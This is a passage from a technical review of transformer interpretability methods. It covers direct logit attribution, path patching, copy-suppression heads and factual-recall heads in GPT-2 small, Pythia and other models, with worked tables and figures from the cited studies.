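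They explain the behavior with a circuit of 26 heads. Some detect that "John" is repeated, others pass that information to the last word of the prompt, and a few write "Mary" there. Direct attribution mainly identifies the heads that write "Mary".

### Five heads with large direct effects

Wang and colleagues started at the logits and worked backwards. To find the heads that affect the logits directly, they introduced a technique called path patching, which goes as follows for a given head:

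1. Run the model on the original sentence, and on a copy in which three unrelated names replace "Mary", "John" and "John".
2. Rerun the original sentence with the head's output at the last word taken from the copy. Hold every other head's output at its original value.
3. Measure the change in the logit difference.

Patching heads 9.6, 9.9 and 10.0 caused a large drop in the logit difference, so these heads normally write towards the right name. Patching heads 10.7 and 11.10 caused a large increase, so they write against it. (Head 10.7 suppresses the tokens it attends to in general, not only names.)

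"Direct" has a slightly different meaning in path patching than in direct logit attribution. Path patching recomputes the MLP layers after the patched head, so part of the measured effect may pass through those layers, of which there are three for head 9.9. Path patching also recomputes the final normalisation instead of freezing it, and compares the head's output with its output on other names rather than with zero.

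*Exploratory Analysis Demo*, a tutorial notebook for the interpretability library TransformerLens, applies direct logit attribution to the same model. It uses eight prompts, made from four sentences by swapping the roles of the two names in each. A learned bias in the final normalisation raises the logit for "John" by about 1 relative to "Mary" whatever the sentence, and the swap cancels this bias. The components' contributions summed to 3.552, the same as the model's average logit difference.

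Direct logit attribution gives the same pattern as path patching. Heads 9.6 and 9.9 contribute a lot, and the other name-copying heads contribute less. Heads 10.7 and 11.10 are strongly negative. Head 10.7 alone adds about −2 to the logit difference between the right and wrong names, which multiplies the odds of the wrong name over the right one by about seven. The MLP layers contribute almost nothing directly. Eight prompts is a small sample, but the agreement suggests that including paths through later MLP layers didn't mislead Wang and colleagues about which heads matter.

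### One head, position by position

Wang and colleagues call heads 9.6, 9.9 and 10.0 name movers. Let $d$ be the unembedding direction of "Mary" minus that of "John". The direct contribution of one name mover is then

$$c_h = \frac{\alpha_M\,(d\cdot o_M) + \alpha_{J1}\,(d\cdot o_{J1}) + \alpha_{J2}\,(d\cdot o_{J2}) + \dots}{\rho}$$

where $M$ is the position of "Mary", $J1$ and $J2$ are those of the two "John"s, and the dots stand for all other positions. If the head copies names, what it writes from $M$ raises "Mary" more than "John", so $d\cdot o_M$ is positive. What it writes from either "John" raises "John" more than "Mary", so the other two products are negative. Since attention weights are never negative, any attention to either "John" lowers the logit difference.

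The table below illustrates this with invented numbers. The OV terms are already divided by $\rho$. The "steered" columns show the effect of lowering the head's attention scores for both occurrences of "John" by 2 before the softmax.

| Source position | OV term | Attention, unsteered | Contribution | Attention, steered | Contribution |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| "Mary" | +5 | 0.40 | +2.00 | 0.61 | +3.05 |
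| First "John" | −5 | 0.30 | −1.50 | 0.06 | −0.30 |
| Second "John" | −5 | 0.10 | −0.50 | 0.02 | −0.10 |
| All others | 0 | 0.20 | 0 | 0.31 | 0 |
| Total | | 1.00 | 0 | 1.00 | +2.65 |

Without steering, the head copies both names perfectly but equally, so it doesn't help the model choose between them. Steering makes the head favor "Mary" by reducing its attention to "John". Because attention weights sum to one, the contribution from "Mary" rises by half even though nothing at that position has changed.

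The two "John" rows also show why the model can't easily solve the task at the last word alone. As TransformerLens notes, a head that puts 0.3 of its attention on each of two "John"s writes the same thing as one that puts 0.6 on a single "John". A copying head at "to" therefore can't count mentions, but the repetition is much easier to detect at the second "John", where a head only has to look for an earlier copy of the current token.

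Heads 10.7 and 11.10 fit the same equation with the signs of the OV terms reversed. They also attend mostly to "Mary", so they push the logit difference down.

### Do the name movers really copy?

Wang and colleagues did not split the attribution by source position, but they reached the same conclusion from several separate measurements.

The name movers put an average of 0.59 of their attention on the right name. Attention alone is weak evidence, so Wang and colleagues also compared it with output. They projected each head's output onto the unembedding direction of a name and plotted the result against the head's attention to that name, adding up the two mentions of the repeated one. The correlation was above 0.81 over 500 samples. (They didn't scale the outputs by the final normalisation, but report that approximate corrections gave similar plots.)

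The weakness of this test is that it used the head's whole output, so the source of the name had to be inferred. If a head that attends to "Mary" also tends to attend to the next word, and picks up the name from there instead, the correlation would look much the same.

Wang and colleagues then tested that inference. They took the residual stream at a name, passed it through the head's OV circuit as if the head attended to nothing else, and applied the final normalisation and the unembedding. The copy score is the share of samples in which the same name was among the five highest-scoring tokens. All three name movers scored above 95%, against less than 20% for an average head. For heads 10.7 and 11.10, they first flipped the sign of the OV circuit. These heads scored 98%, against 12% for an average head.

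That is strong evidence that these heads would copy a name if they attended to it fully. But the test doesn't quite split their direct logit attribution, because it used the residual stream just after the first MLP layer, while a head in layer 9 reads the residual stream after eight more layers have added to it.

On ten prompts, Chen and colleagues checked the inputs these heads receive by comparing what the three name movers write from each source position with the actual attention output. The cosine similarity (1 for the same direction, 0 for unrelated ones) averaged 0.93 for the position of the right name and 0.08 for the start-of-text token, so the name is unlikely to come from somewhere else.

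The best causal test comes from *Copying Before Suppression* (Dahiya and Blondin, 2026), which studied other models: Pythia, an open family with checkpoints from throughout training. Early in training, these models do worse than chance. After 2,000 steps, the 160-million-parameter version preferred the right name in only 31.7% of cases, with a mean logit difference of −0.75. Dahiya and Blondin identified a set of heads partly responsible for this preference for the wrong name. They then changed only those heads' value vectors at the first mention of the repeated name, replacing them with values from a sentence that had the other name there. The heads' contribution moved towards the substituted name in all four models they tested.

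Because this edit changes the values but not the queries or keys, it isolates the OV term in the equation above. Dahiya and Blondin also used a stricter measure than the logit difference. They took the right name's logit and subtracted the larger of two others, the repeated name's and that of a name absent from the sentence. This measure can't rise merely because the logit for "John" falls. It rose by 0.97 in the 160-million-parameter model and by 0.21 in the one-billion-parameter model.

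Early in training, these models give results like those in the table's unsteered columns, but worse. They have learned to copy names but not yet which name to leave out. Replacing the copying heads' outputs with their average over sentences without a repeated name raised the logit difference by 0.18 to 0.80, depending on the model.

The label "name mover" doesn't fully describe these heads, though. Wang and colleagues found that most of them, and the negative ones, also affect the next-token prediction on repeated sequences of random tokens, where there is no indirect object to identify. In their preliminary look at GPT-2 medium, a few heads again had most of the direct effect, but some of them attended to neither name.

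### The heads that steer

To find what lowers the name movers' attention to "John", Wang and colleagues used path patching again, this time changing each earlier head's output only where it feeds into the name movers' queries at the last word. Four heads stood out, 7.3, 7.9, 8.6 and 8.10. From the last word, these heads put an average of 0.51 of their attention on the second "John", and patching them made the name movers attend more to the first "John". Wang and colleagues call them S-inhibition heads, where S stands for the subject of the sentence.

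These heads write little to the logits themselves. The heads with large direct effects are all in later layers, and in the notebook's layer-by-layer attribution, almost all of the preference for the right name is added in layer 9. The answer still depends on these earlier heads. The 26-head circuit keeps 87% of the full model's logit difference when all heads outside it are replaced by their average outputs. When Wang and colleagues also knocked out the four S-inhibition heads, the difference fell to 0.24 logits.

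They went on to ask what information these heads carry. One candidate was the identity of the repeated name (the token signal), and another was the place where it first occurred (the position signal). To separate them, they replaced the four heads' outputs with outputs from altered sentences. Swapping the first two names, for instance, inverts the position signal but leaves the token signal intact. The resulting logit differences were:

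| | Position signal intact | Position signal inverted |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Token signal intact | 3.55 | −0.99 |
| Token signal from an unrelated name | 2.45 | −1.96 |
| Token signal inverted | 1.77 | −3.16 |

When both signals are inverted, the name movers attend to the first "John" and copy it. Changing the outputs of four heads that have very little direct effect on the logits shifts the logit difference by 6.7.

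Wang and colleagues summarize the table as $2.31\,p + 0.99\,t$, where $p$ is 1 for an intact position signal and −1 for an inverted one, and $t$ is 1, 0 or −1 for the three rows. The average error is 7% of the original logit difference. All six measured values exceed the formula's by 0.14 to 0.45, so a small constant would have improved the fit. The benchmark *MIB* (2025) repeated the experiment on its own sentences, included a constant, and obtained $0.048 + 2.005\,p + 0.768\,t$. In both versions the position signal has more than twice the weight of the token signal.

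The position signal comes partly from induction heads, which is surprising because they usually serve to copy words. Heads 5.5 and 6.9 attend from the second "John" to the word after the first "John", but here the S-inhibition heads use their output to locate the first "John", and the word itself isn't copied. Duplicate-token heads attend from the second "John" directly to the first and provide the same signal. When Wang and colleagues replaced the outputs of the induction and duplicate-token heads with outputs from sentences with an altered position signal, this caused at least 88% of the drop that came from patching the S-inhibition heads. Outputs from sentences with different names in the same places had less than 8% of that effect.

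All this work takes place at the second "John", so an attribution at the last word doesn't include it. The attribution also doesn't show how much the first MLP layer matters, because the layer's direct contribution is small even though knocking it out reverses the sign of the logit difference.

The circuit suggests that repeating the right name as well as the wrong one could confuse the model. Wang and colleagues tested this by inserting a sentence such as "Mary had a good day" before the final clause. The mean logit difference fell to 1.23, and GPT-2 small preferred the wrong name in 23.4% of cases. When the extra sentence mentioned the wrong name instead, the model preferred the wrong name in only 0.4% of cases, so the added length didn't cause the errors. The researchers admit that someone could have thought of these examples without knowing the circuit.

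Other models may split this task differently among their heads. Dahiya and Blondin searched the fully trained 160-million-parameter Pythia model for the head whose replacement most weakens the preference for the right name. They found head 8.9, which puts 93% of its attention on the second mention of the repeated name and writes strongly against that name's logit. Direct attribution would show at least part of this head's effect, unlike that of the S-inhibition heads in GPT-2 small. At the low point in training, head 8.9 put less than 1% of its attention on the second mention. Transplanting its final weights into the early model raised the logit difference from −0.75 to 0.85.

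### Explaining where a head attends

The direct split takes attention weights as given, but in IOI the weights are the interesting part. Researchers have since tried to extend attribution to the weights.

An attention score, before the softmax, is a product of the residual streams at two positions. Leaving out normalisation and constants, the score that a head gives to source position $j$ from destination $i$ is $s_{ij} = x_i^{\top} W_{QK}\, x_j$, where $W_{QK}$ holds the weights of its QK circuit. If one writes $x_i$ as a sum of parts $a_k$ and $x_j$ as a sum of parts $b_m$, the score becomes a sum over pairs:

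$$s_{ij} = \sum_k \sum_m a_k^{\top} W_{QK}\, b_m$$

In IOI, one such pair would be the output of head 8.6 at the last word and the embedding of "John" at its first mention. Terms like these should be negative if Wang and colleagues' account is right.

Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions*, apply this expansion to Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku. The parts in their expansion are features, which are directions in the residual stream that a separately trained network, called a sparse autoencoder, extracts. Features often have a recognizable meaning. Given the prompt "I always loved visiting Aunt Sally. Whenever I was feeling sad, Aunt", the model predicts "Sally". Anthropic's earlier method froze the attention patterns, as the direct split does. The strong link it found from "Sally" in the prompt to this prediction is real but explains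 very little.

In the expansion, part of the relevant heads' score for "Sally" comes from a general tendency to attend to names, and part comes from a match between features for names of aunts and uncles at both positions. Kamath and colleagues then removed the aunt-or-uncle features at "Sally", but only from the input to the chosen heads' QK circuits. The model stopped repeating "Sally" and predicted generic aunt names instead. This required editing between 3% and 10% of all heads. When they froze the attention of the remaining heads, they needed fewer than half as many edits, so other heads probably compensate for the edits.

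This is a real advance on taking attention as given, but it explains only scores, and a position's attention weight also depends on the scores of all the other positions. In the invented example above, the weight on "Mary" rises from 0.40 to 0.61 while its score stays the same, so expanding only that score would reveal nothing about the cause. Kamath and colleagues acknowledge the problem. Their method computes the terms for every position, including negative ones, but finding the inhibitory terms that matter still takes manual inspection. IOI isn't among their case studies, and it would be a demanding one because most of the mechanism is inhibition. *Sparse Attention Decomposition Applied to Circuit Tracing* (2024) does trace IOI in GPT-2 small, using singular vectors instead of features. It mostly follows a head only where a single source position gets more than half of the head's attention,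 and a name mover that averages 0.59 will probably fall below that threshold on some sentences.

Chen and colleagues take a different route with a method called UNPACK, which starts from the direct split and keeps going:

1. Give each component credit equal to its direct contribution.
2. Divide a head's credit among source positions, in proportion to attention weight times OV term.
3. Pass the credit at each source position back to the earlier components that shaped the head's attention score or its value vector. (MLP layers get a similar treatment, neuron by neuron.)
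4. Repeat until all the credit has reached the input tokens.

The procedure needs one run of the model and no interventions. Chen and colleagues tested several versions on 100 IOI sentences in GPT-2 small and recorded how often the right name received more credit than any other token.

| Credit passes back through | First division among positions | Right name first | Same, ignoring the start-of-text token |
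| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Keys only | By effect on the answer | 2% | 38% |
| Keys, queries and values | By effect on the answer | 64% | 99% |
| Keys, queries and values | By match with the attention layer's actual output | 97% | 98% |

The 97% figure comes from the last version, which replaces the direct split in step 2 with a different rule. The direct split gives 64%, and nearly all its failures are due to the start-of-text token, where heads tend to put attention that isn't needed elsewhere. The gap between the first row and the others is much larger, because tracing credit through the keys alone misses the S-inhibition heads' main influence, which is through the queries.

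UNPACK also distinguishes between the two mentions of "John". When Chen and colleagues traced the logit of "John" minus that of "Mary", the first "John" received 22.2% of the positive credit and the second 7.3%. In control sentences with three different names, the third name received 23.9% of the credit for its own logit and 8.7% of the credit for the logit of another name in the sentence. The second "John" therefore gets about as much credit for "John" as an unrelated name would. Chen and colleagues conclude that the circuit's suppression cancels the ordinary effect of copying at this position. The first "John" also received more credit than the second in all five Pythia models tested, which ranged from 160 million to 6.9 billion parameters.

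The trace can also start at a head instead of at the logits. When it started from the name movers and followed their queries, an S-inhibition head typically ranked first among the earlier heads. Without any patching, this recovers the connection between S-inhibition heads and name movers that the direct split leaves out.

However, the later steps depend on choices that the direct split doesn't need. UNPACK gives keys, queries and values a third of the credit each, only for symmetry. It also needs a limit for cases where positive and negative contributions nearly cancel, because dividing by their small sum would hugely inflate the credit. Without that limit, on a sample of ten sentences, the first "John" received much less credit than the second, the reverse of the main result. The ordering is stable across a wide range of limits, but the percentages can't be measured in the model independently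 of the method.

### Why a name at all?

This is the task behind the objection from Chughtai and colleagues that comparing two names leaves out why the model predicts a name at all. The notebook's figures give an idea of how much is missing. For one sentence about John giving away a bottle of milk, the leading candidates were:

| Token | Logit | Probability |
| --- | --- | --- |
| "Mary" | 18.09 | 70.1% |
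| "the" | 15.38 | 4.7% |
| "John" | 15.35 | 4.5% |
| "them" | 15.25 | 4.1% |

The logit for "Mary" is 2.74 higher than the logit for "John" and 2.71 higher than the logit for "the". The analysis explains only the margin over "John". Across Wang and colleagues' full set of sentences, the right name beats the wrong one nearly every time, but its average probability is only 49%. Most of the rest must go to words that the comparison leaves out. The early Pythia checkpoint gave the names even less probability, 2.4% for the repeated name and 1.2% for the right one, so the logit difference there compares two unlikely continuations.

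Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, see the omission as a strength because it isolates the choice between the two names. Chughtai and colleagues don't dispute that this choice is worth studying, but they think such studies should say explicitly what they leave unexplained. That seems fair, since readers can easily mistake "the IOI circuit" for a full account of how GPT-2 small completes the sentence.

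Heimersheim and Nanda warn that a logit difference can rise because the right answer's logit rose or because the wrong answer's fell. In patching experiments that start from a sentence where the model favours the wrong name, even an edit that damages the model indiscriminately may look like an improvement. Direct attribution doesn't damage the model, but if it reports only the difference, it also can't distinguish a head that raises the logit for "Mary" by 2 from one that lowers the logit for "John" by 2. Projecting each head's output onto the two names separately distinguishes these cases and takes almost no extra computation.

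## A head that suppresses the token it attends to

In the indirect-object task, head 10.7 of GPT-2 small attends mostly to the right answer, "Mary", and makes it less likely. Wang and colleagues, who had studied the head on only one kind of sentence, speculated that it helps the model hedge, which would limit the loss when the prediction is wrong. In *Copy Suppression*, McDougall, Conmy and colleagues (2023) examined the same head on ordinary web text and described its behavior more specifically. If earlier layers predict a token that already appears in the text, the head attends to that token and lowers its logit, which they call copy suppression.

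### The three steps

Their main example is the phrase "All's fair in love and", which should continue with "war".

1. At "and", components in earlier layers predict that "love" will come again.
2. Head 10.7 attends from "and" back to "love".
3. The head's output lowers the logit of "love", and "war" comes out ahead.

McDougall, Conmy and Rushing report in their blog post *All's Fair in Love and Love* that GPT-2 small produces "love and love" without the head. Without it, the model also repeats "cocaine" after "successfully stopped cocaine and". The head lowers the logit for "cocaine" there, and the original text continues with "alcohol".

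This also explains the odd behavior on names. The name movers in layer 9 predict "Mary", so head 10.7 attends to "Mary" and lowers it. McDougall and colleagues tested this by replacing what the head receives from the name movers with their output on sentences about other people. The head then attended to "Mary" only slightly more than to the first "John", a difference of 0.08. So the head doesn't seem to do anything specific to indirect objects. On repeated sequences of random tokens, it also lowers the token that an induction head would raise, more strongly than any other head in the model does.

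### Reading the suppression from the weights

To test the third step without choosing any prompts, McDougall and colleagues computed a table from the head's OV circuit:

$$M = W_U\,W_O W_V\,\text{MLP}_0(W_E)$$

This is the same table of source and output tokens used for the one-layer models, except that the first MLP layer's output, $\text{MLP}_0(W_E)$, replaces the plain embedding. Each column corresponds to one source token. If the diagonal is strongly negative, attending to a token lowers that token's logit.

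The reason for the change is that later layers of GPT-2 small seem to recognize tokens mainly by that output. When McDougall and colleagues deleted the original embedding from the residual stream just after the first MLP layer, the model's average loss fell slightly, from 3.047 to 3.044.

For 84.70% of the vocabulary, the diagonal entry was among the ten most negative in its column of about 50,000, and for 98.86% it was in the lowest 5%. This is a stricter test than the eigenvalue test for copying heads, which can miss individual tokens that behave differently from the rest. The exceptions are mostly function words such as "of", "that" and "the".

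McDougall and colleagues used a second table to test where the head attends. The query is a token's unembedding direction, which stands in for a residual stream that predicts that token. The key is the first MLP layer's output for a token in the text. For 95.72% of tokens, the best-matching key was the token's own. When the MLP output was used for both query and key, tokens matched themselves much less reliably. This suggests that the head responds to predictions and doesn't just match similar vectors, which was a possible explanation because GPT-2 uses the same matrix for embedding and unembedding.

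### Does it happen on real text?

By layer 10, a source position holds far more than its own token, so the weights could be misleading. McDougall and colleagues therefore took pairs of positions in web text where the head put more than 10% of its attention on the source. They projected the contribution from that source alone onto every token's unembedding direction. This is the split by source position, applied to the whole vocabulary instead of one pair of candidates. The source token was among the ten most suppressed tokens in 78.24% of cases.

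That is close to the figure from the weights. The suppression is less precise than the name suggests, though. The source token was the most suppressed token in only about 36% of pairs. In another 42%, it was in the top ten but another token came first, and in 90% of those cases that token was a variant of the source token, such as its plural or another form of the same verb. In a recipe that begins with "Wrap", for example, the head lowers "wrapping" where the text continues with "sealing".

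These cases were chosen for high attention, so they don't show that the head's usefulness comes from copy suppression. To test this, McDougall and colleagues sampled from the 5% of predictions that the head improved most, which account for half of its total benefit. They counted a case as copy suppression if some token in the text was among the top ten predictions before the head acted, among the two tokens the head attended to most, and among the ten tokens it lowered most. In the sample, 80% of cases met all three conditions.

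### How much of the head is copy suppression?

Most of head 10.7's effect on the loss goes straight to the logits, so direct attribution suits it better than it suits most heads. McDougall and colleagues measured how much of the direct effect their description covers by deleting everything else the head does:

- They kept what the head writes from a source position only if the token there was among the 5% of source tokens that the model, before the head, considered most likely to come next. They replaced the rest with averages.
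- From what was left, they kept only the part that lowers the source token's own logit.

They then compared the model's predictions with the originals using KL divergence, which measures how far one probability distribution is from another. The divergence was 23.1% of what it was when they replaced the head's whole direct effect with an average. By this measure, copy suppression explains 76.9% of the head's direct effect. The figure was 95.2% with only the first restriction and 81.1% with only the second.

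The procedure that gives 76.9% for head 10.7 also preserves more than half of the effect of many other heads in layers 9 to 11, although none scores as high. The result also depends on the measure. Copy suppression accounts for 82% of the head's average benefit to the loss, but only 45% of its effect when increases and decreases in loss both count. The head increases the loss on almost as many predictions as it improves. KL divergence gives little weight to tokens that were already unlikely, and some of the head's effect is on those tokens.

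The account of where the head attends is also incomplete. The ablation takes the attention weights from the real run. When McDougall and colleagues instead recomputed them using only the unembedding direction of each candidate token, they recovered 25% of the effect. Adding related words and fitting two adjustment numbers for every token in the vocabulary raised this to 61%. Something else in the residual stream helps direct the head, and they don't know what it is. In their blog post, they say they long believed the unembedding direction was the main input, because they had run only experiments that made it look that way.

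### Why would training produce such a head?

Hedging makes sense in principle because confident mistakes add so much to the loss. Raising the right token's probability from 0.90 to 0.99 reduces the loss by about 0.1 nats, whereas lowering it from 0.10 to 0.01 adds 2.3. McDougall and colleagues found that most heads in GPT-2 small make the model more overconfident and that head 10.7 does the most to reduce overconfidence. (They also write that removing the head turns an overconfident model into an underconfident one, which contradicts their measurement and is probably a slip.) But any head that lowers leading predictions is likely to reduce overconfidence, regardless of why it formed.

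Alternatively, the head may correct crude copying by earlier layers. A word such as "cocaine" becomes more likely once it has appeared, and early heads may learn to repeat such words too readily. This would explain why the head doesn't suppress function words, since one "of" does little to predict another. However, function words also have shorter unembedding vectors than average, so the model may be less confident about them. If so, the lack of suppression also fits the hedging theory.

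The third theory is that suppressing heads compensate for a shared embedding matrix. Using the same matrix to embed and unembed tokens gives each token a high score for following itself, which a suppressing head could cancel. Pythia models use separate matrices and still have copy suppression, though it is weaker. Sharing may therefore strengthen such heads, but it can't be the whole explanation.

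McDougall and colleagues suggested checking whether suppressing heads form at the same time as copying. Dahiya and Blondin have since found that their Pythia models copy the wrong name before the suppressing head becomes active. Transplanting that head's final weights into the early models closed 35% to 68% of the gap in logit difference between the early and fully trained models, depending on model size. Two separately trained GPT-2 models showed the same order. Replacing the output of the future suppressing head had almost no effect at step 1,500, but at the end of training it lowered the logit difference by 1.9 in one model and 1.5 in the other.

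This favors the theory that suppression corrects earlier copying, though not decisively. Dahiya and Blondin didn't test whether suppression would still develop if copying were disrupted during training, and they say they can't explain why copying comes first. They also selected heads that help with the name task, which head 10.7 doesn't. The first two theories may partly overlap, because indiscriminate copying can make a model overconfident.

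### Suppressing heads that help

Whether suppression helps depends on where the head attends. Merullo, Eickhoff and Pavlick (2023) found in *Circuit Component Reuse Across Tasks in Transformer Language Models* that head 19.1 in GPT-2 medium attends to the second mention of the wrong name and lowers that name's logit. Path patching showed it to be the most important head for predicting the indirect object correctly. The earlier heads that influence its queries are mostly different from those that influence the name movers, which may explain why it doesn't attend to the right name.

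Merullo and colleagues suggest that the larger model can separate the two kinds of attention because of its size. The smallest Pythia model in Dahiya and Blondin's main experiments counts against this, because it has the same number of layers and heads as GPT-2 small, yet its head 8.9 works like head 19.1. GPT-2 medium may also have heads more like 10.7. When McDougall and colleagues ran their attention test on all of GPT-2 medium's heads, the two that stood out were among the three that most strongly suppress the right name.

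A second task shows that head 19.1 can suppress more than names. Merullo and colleagues described three colored objects to the model and asked for the color of one. The model always named one of the three colors but was right only 49.6% of the time. Head 19.1 was nearly inactive, with most of its attention on the first token of the prompt. When the researchers made the head split its attention between the two wrong colors, accuracy rose to 78.1%. This requires knowing the answer, so it isn't a way to improve the model. But it is good evidence that the head's OV circuit lowers the logit of whatever token the head attends to, and that the model had not directed the head's attention to the wrong colors.

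A model trained on Sudoku has heads that suppress tokens for a different reason. Kniazev and Fijalkow (2026), in *Transformers Linearly Represent Highly Structured World Models*, trained an eight-layer transformer on step-by-step solutions, with one token for each way of placing a digit in a cell. The model solves 97.5% of new puzzles. Many heads in its middle layers attend to one region of the grid, such as a box or a stack (three boxes, one above another). They used direct attribution to examine one head that attends to a stack. The head lowered the logits for placing a 5 anywhere in a column that already contained one, and raised them if the column had no 5.

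Kniazev and Fijalkow then replaced three heads' outputs with averages, one head at a time, and measured the logits of illegal placements:

| Region the head reads | Change in that region | Change in a comparable region |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Columns 4 to 6 | +1.43 | −0.17 |
| Rows 7 to 9 | +1.69 | −0.22 |
| Central box | +0.94 | −0.11 |

These heads apply a rule of the game, which differs slightly from copy suppression. A 5 in the top cell of a column lowers the logit for a 5 in the bottom cell, which is a different token and may never have appeared in the sequence. A table of each token's effect on itself would miss most of this suppression. Kniazev and Fijalkow sorted the heads' total output by whether a digit was present but did not split it by source position, so they haven't shown that the suppression comes from the position where the digit was placed. They also don't fully explain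 what determines where the heads attend.

### What an attention map leaves out

Suppose two heads have identical attention maps, each putting 0.5 of its attention on "love", but their OV terms for that word's logit are +4 and −4. Before normalisation, the first head adds 2 to the logit and the second subtracts 2. Anyone who assumed that a head promotes the token it attends to would mistake head 10.7 for a copying head.

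A head can suppress the token it attends to when a prompt contradicts a fact the model learned in training, for example by placing the Eiffel Tower in Rome. *Competition of Mechanisms* (2024) traced what determines whether GPT-2 small outputs the false answer in the prompt or the true one. The heads with the largest effects in either direction all attend mainly to the false answer. Some copy it, while heads 10.7 and 11.10 lower its logit. These two heads supply about 70% of the direct contributions that favor the true answer over the false one. Removing both cut the rate of true answers from 4.13% to 0.65%.

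Campregher and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing Facts or Just Copies?*, conclude that heads like these two suppress copying in general rather than recognize falsehoods, because strengthening them can also inhibit correct facts. McDougall and colleagues' account would predict this inhibition when the prompt states the truth. How the roles are divided among heads also varies between models. *On the Generalizability of "Competition of Mechanisms"* (2025) found a single head in Llama 3.1 8B that strongly favors the false answer, but several heads contributed to the true answer.

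Attention can also be a misleading guide to which part of the prompt a suppressing head uses. Han-yu Wang (2026), in *Function-Vector Heads Are Two Populations*, gave three Pythia models four labeled examples of a numerical rule and a fifth case to label. Some heads supported the right label and others, called cancellers, worked against it. Cancellers attended less than supporting heads to the example labels and more to the commas and spaces between items. But splitting by source position showed that 20 of 27 cancellers got most of their contribution from the examples and the question. Wang then took the strongest canceller in each of the six combinations of model and task and shuffled its value vectors among the source positions, without changing its attention. This removed 52% to 83% of the head's negative contribution.

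Removing the cancellers raised accuracy by 2.4 to 6.8 percentage points in all six combinations. The models started only slightly above chance, at 55% to 61% on a choice between two labels, so these heads may matter less on tasks the models do well. The sign of a head's contribution can also change with the task. One group of cancellers from the rule task supported the right answer when the model had to give antonyms, and removing that group lowered the right answer's logit by 1.56.

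The same kind of split is useful in much larger models. *How Do LLMs Change Predictions Under Negation?* (2026) selected five heads in Gemma 3 12B that help change the model's answer when a prompt is negated. For one of these heads, the researchers replaced only what the head reads from the answer tokens with its value from the prompt without negation. The original answer's log-probability rose by 0.129 nats and the alternative's fell by 0.028, so the head's contribution from those tokens helps suppress the original answer.

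## Factual recall, split between subject and relation tokens

Most of the heads described so far copy or suppress a word that is already in the text. To complete "The Colosseum is in the country of", a model has to supply "Italy", which isn't in the prompt. The prompt gives two separate clues. The subject, "The Colosseum", points to Italy but also to Rome and ruins. The relation, "is in the country of", points to any country.

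Chughtai and colleagues used the split by source position to find out whether each head uses the subject, the relation or both. They concluded that the model mostly adds up many contributions rather than looking up the single fact it needs. A large part of these contributions depend on only the subject or only the relation, and the correct answer scores highest because both support it.

### Sorting heads by what they read

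The researchers wrote 106 prompts for ten relations, such as the sport a person plays, the country a landmark is in and the main nutrient in a food. They mostly studied Pythia-2.8b. They kept a prompt only if the right answer was among the model's ten highest-scoring tokens, and the right answer usually ranked first.

On each prompt they also tracked plausible wrong answers. For "Kobe Bryant plays the sport of", these included facts about Bryant that aren't sports ("NBA", "Lakers", "USA") and sports that Bryant didn't play ("tennis", "golf", "football"). Without these wrong answers, a head that recalls Bryant's sport would look the same as a head that raises the logits of every sport, because both raise the logit of "basketball".

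For each head, they then averaged the direct contributions to the right answer from the subject's tokens and from the relation's tokens separately, over all prompts with the same relation. They called a head a subject head if the subject's average was more than ten times the relation's, a relation head if the relation's was more than ten times the subject's, and a mixed head otherwise. Among the ten heads that contributed most to each prompt, 37% were subject heads, 33% relation heads and 30% mixed heads.

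### What the heads and MLP layers add

A subject head extracts the same kind of fact whatever the prompt asks for. Given "Michael Jordan is from the country of", some subject head still raises "basketball". When Chughtai and colleagues set such heads' attention on the subject to 1, the highest-scoring tokens included:

| Head | "Michael Jordan" | "David Beckham" | "The Colosseum" |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
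| 21.9 | basketball | soccer | fight |
| 17.2 | USA, Chicago | London, UK | Italy, Rome |
| 17.17 | Jordan, Nile | (none above 1%) | Italy, Roma |

Head 21.9 appears to specialize in sports on some prompts, but not on the Colosseum prompt. On a wider set of prompts, it also promotes words for fighting, guns and alcohol. Head 17.17 seems to process the "Jordan" in "Michael Jordan" as the name of the country.

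The relation can still affect how strongly a subject head attends to the subject. Head 17.2, for example, attends more to the subject when the prompt asks for a country or city. The researchers found only a few such cases, all involving countries, and considered them relatively unimportant.

Subject heads may help explain the reversal curse, in which a model trained on "A is B" doesn't learn "B is A". A head that extracts B when it attends to A doesn't help the model recall A from B. The evidence for this explanation is only indirect.

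Relation heads raise the logits of many answers of the right type and hardly distinguish between them. On "Michael Jordan plays the sport of", the most important relation head raises the logits of "soccer", "tennis", "ballet" and "violin" more than that of "basketball". It appears to promote things that one can play. When the researchers swapped the outputs of the top five relation heads between prompts about different athletes, the model did no worse on average.

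MLP layers at the last word also raise the logits of the whole category of answers. For the capital of England, their combined output raises "Budapest", "Oslo" and "Birmingham" most. For the Eiffel Tower's country, the top token is "Niger". On average, the layers raise the right answer less than the leading wrong answers of the same type. The researchers examined only part of what MLP layers do, and didn't divide this contribution among neurons.

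Mixed heads draw on both clues at once, which their total contribution doesn't show. Here is head 22.15 on "Michael Jordan plays the sport of":

| Token | From the subject | From the relation | Whole head |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| basketball | 0.397 | 1.026 | 1.427 |
| games | about 0.27 | 1.082 | 1.354 |
| sports | 0.344 | 0.990 | 1.340 |

(The subject's figure for "games" follows from the other two. The prefix "Fact:", which began every prompt, accounts for small differences in the sums.)

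Most of this head's total of 1.427 comes from the relation tokens, which alone would rank "games" first, so the total doesn't show that the head recalls Jordan's sport. The subject tokens alone rank "basketball" first, but only 0.04 ahead of "football". That lead grows to at least 0.16 in the total because the relation tokens also favor "basketball" over "football".

### How insufficient contributions add up

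The same thing happens across the whole model on this prompt. Subject heads raise "basketball", "NBA", "USA" and "Chicago". Relation heads and MLP layers raise "soccer", "tennis", "squash" and "basketball". Both groups raise "basketball", while many other tokens get support from only one.

Chughtai and colleagues illustrate the principle with a model that has to decide whether a number is divisible by 6. It could memorize the multiples of 6. Alternatively, one circuit could add 1 for numbers divisible by 2, another could add 1 for numbers divisible by 3, and a constant could subtract 1.5. A positive total means "yes":

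| Number | Divisible by 2 | Divisible by 3 | Constant | Total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 8 | +1 | 0 | −1.5 | −0.5 |
| 9 | 0 | +1 | −1.5 | −0.5 |
| 12 | +1 | +1 | −1.5 | +0.5 |

Neither circuit can detect multiples of 6, but their sum can.

They call a computation additive if several components each raise the correct answer's logit, their outputs differ in kind, and their sum favors the correct answer even when individual components don't. The second condition excludes the uninteresting case of two identical heads that only make the model more confident.

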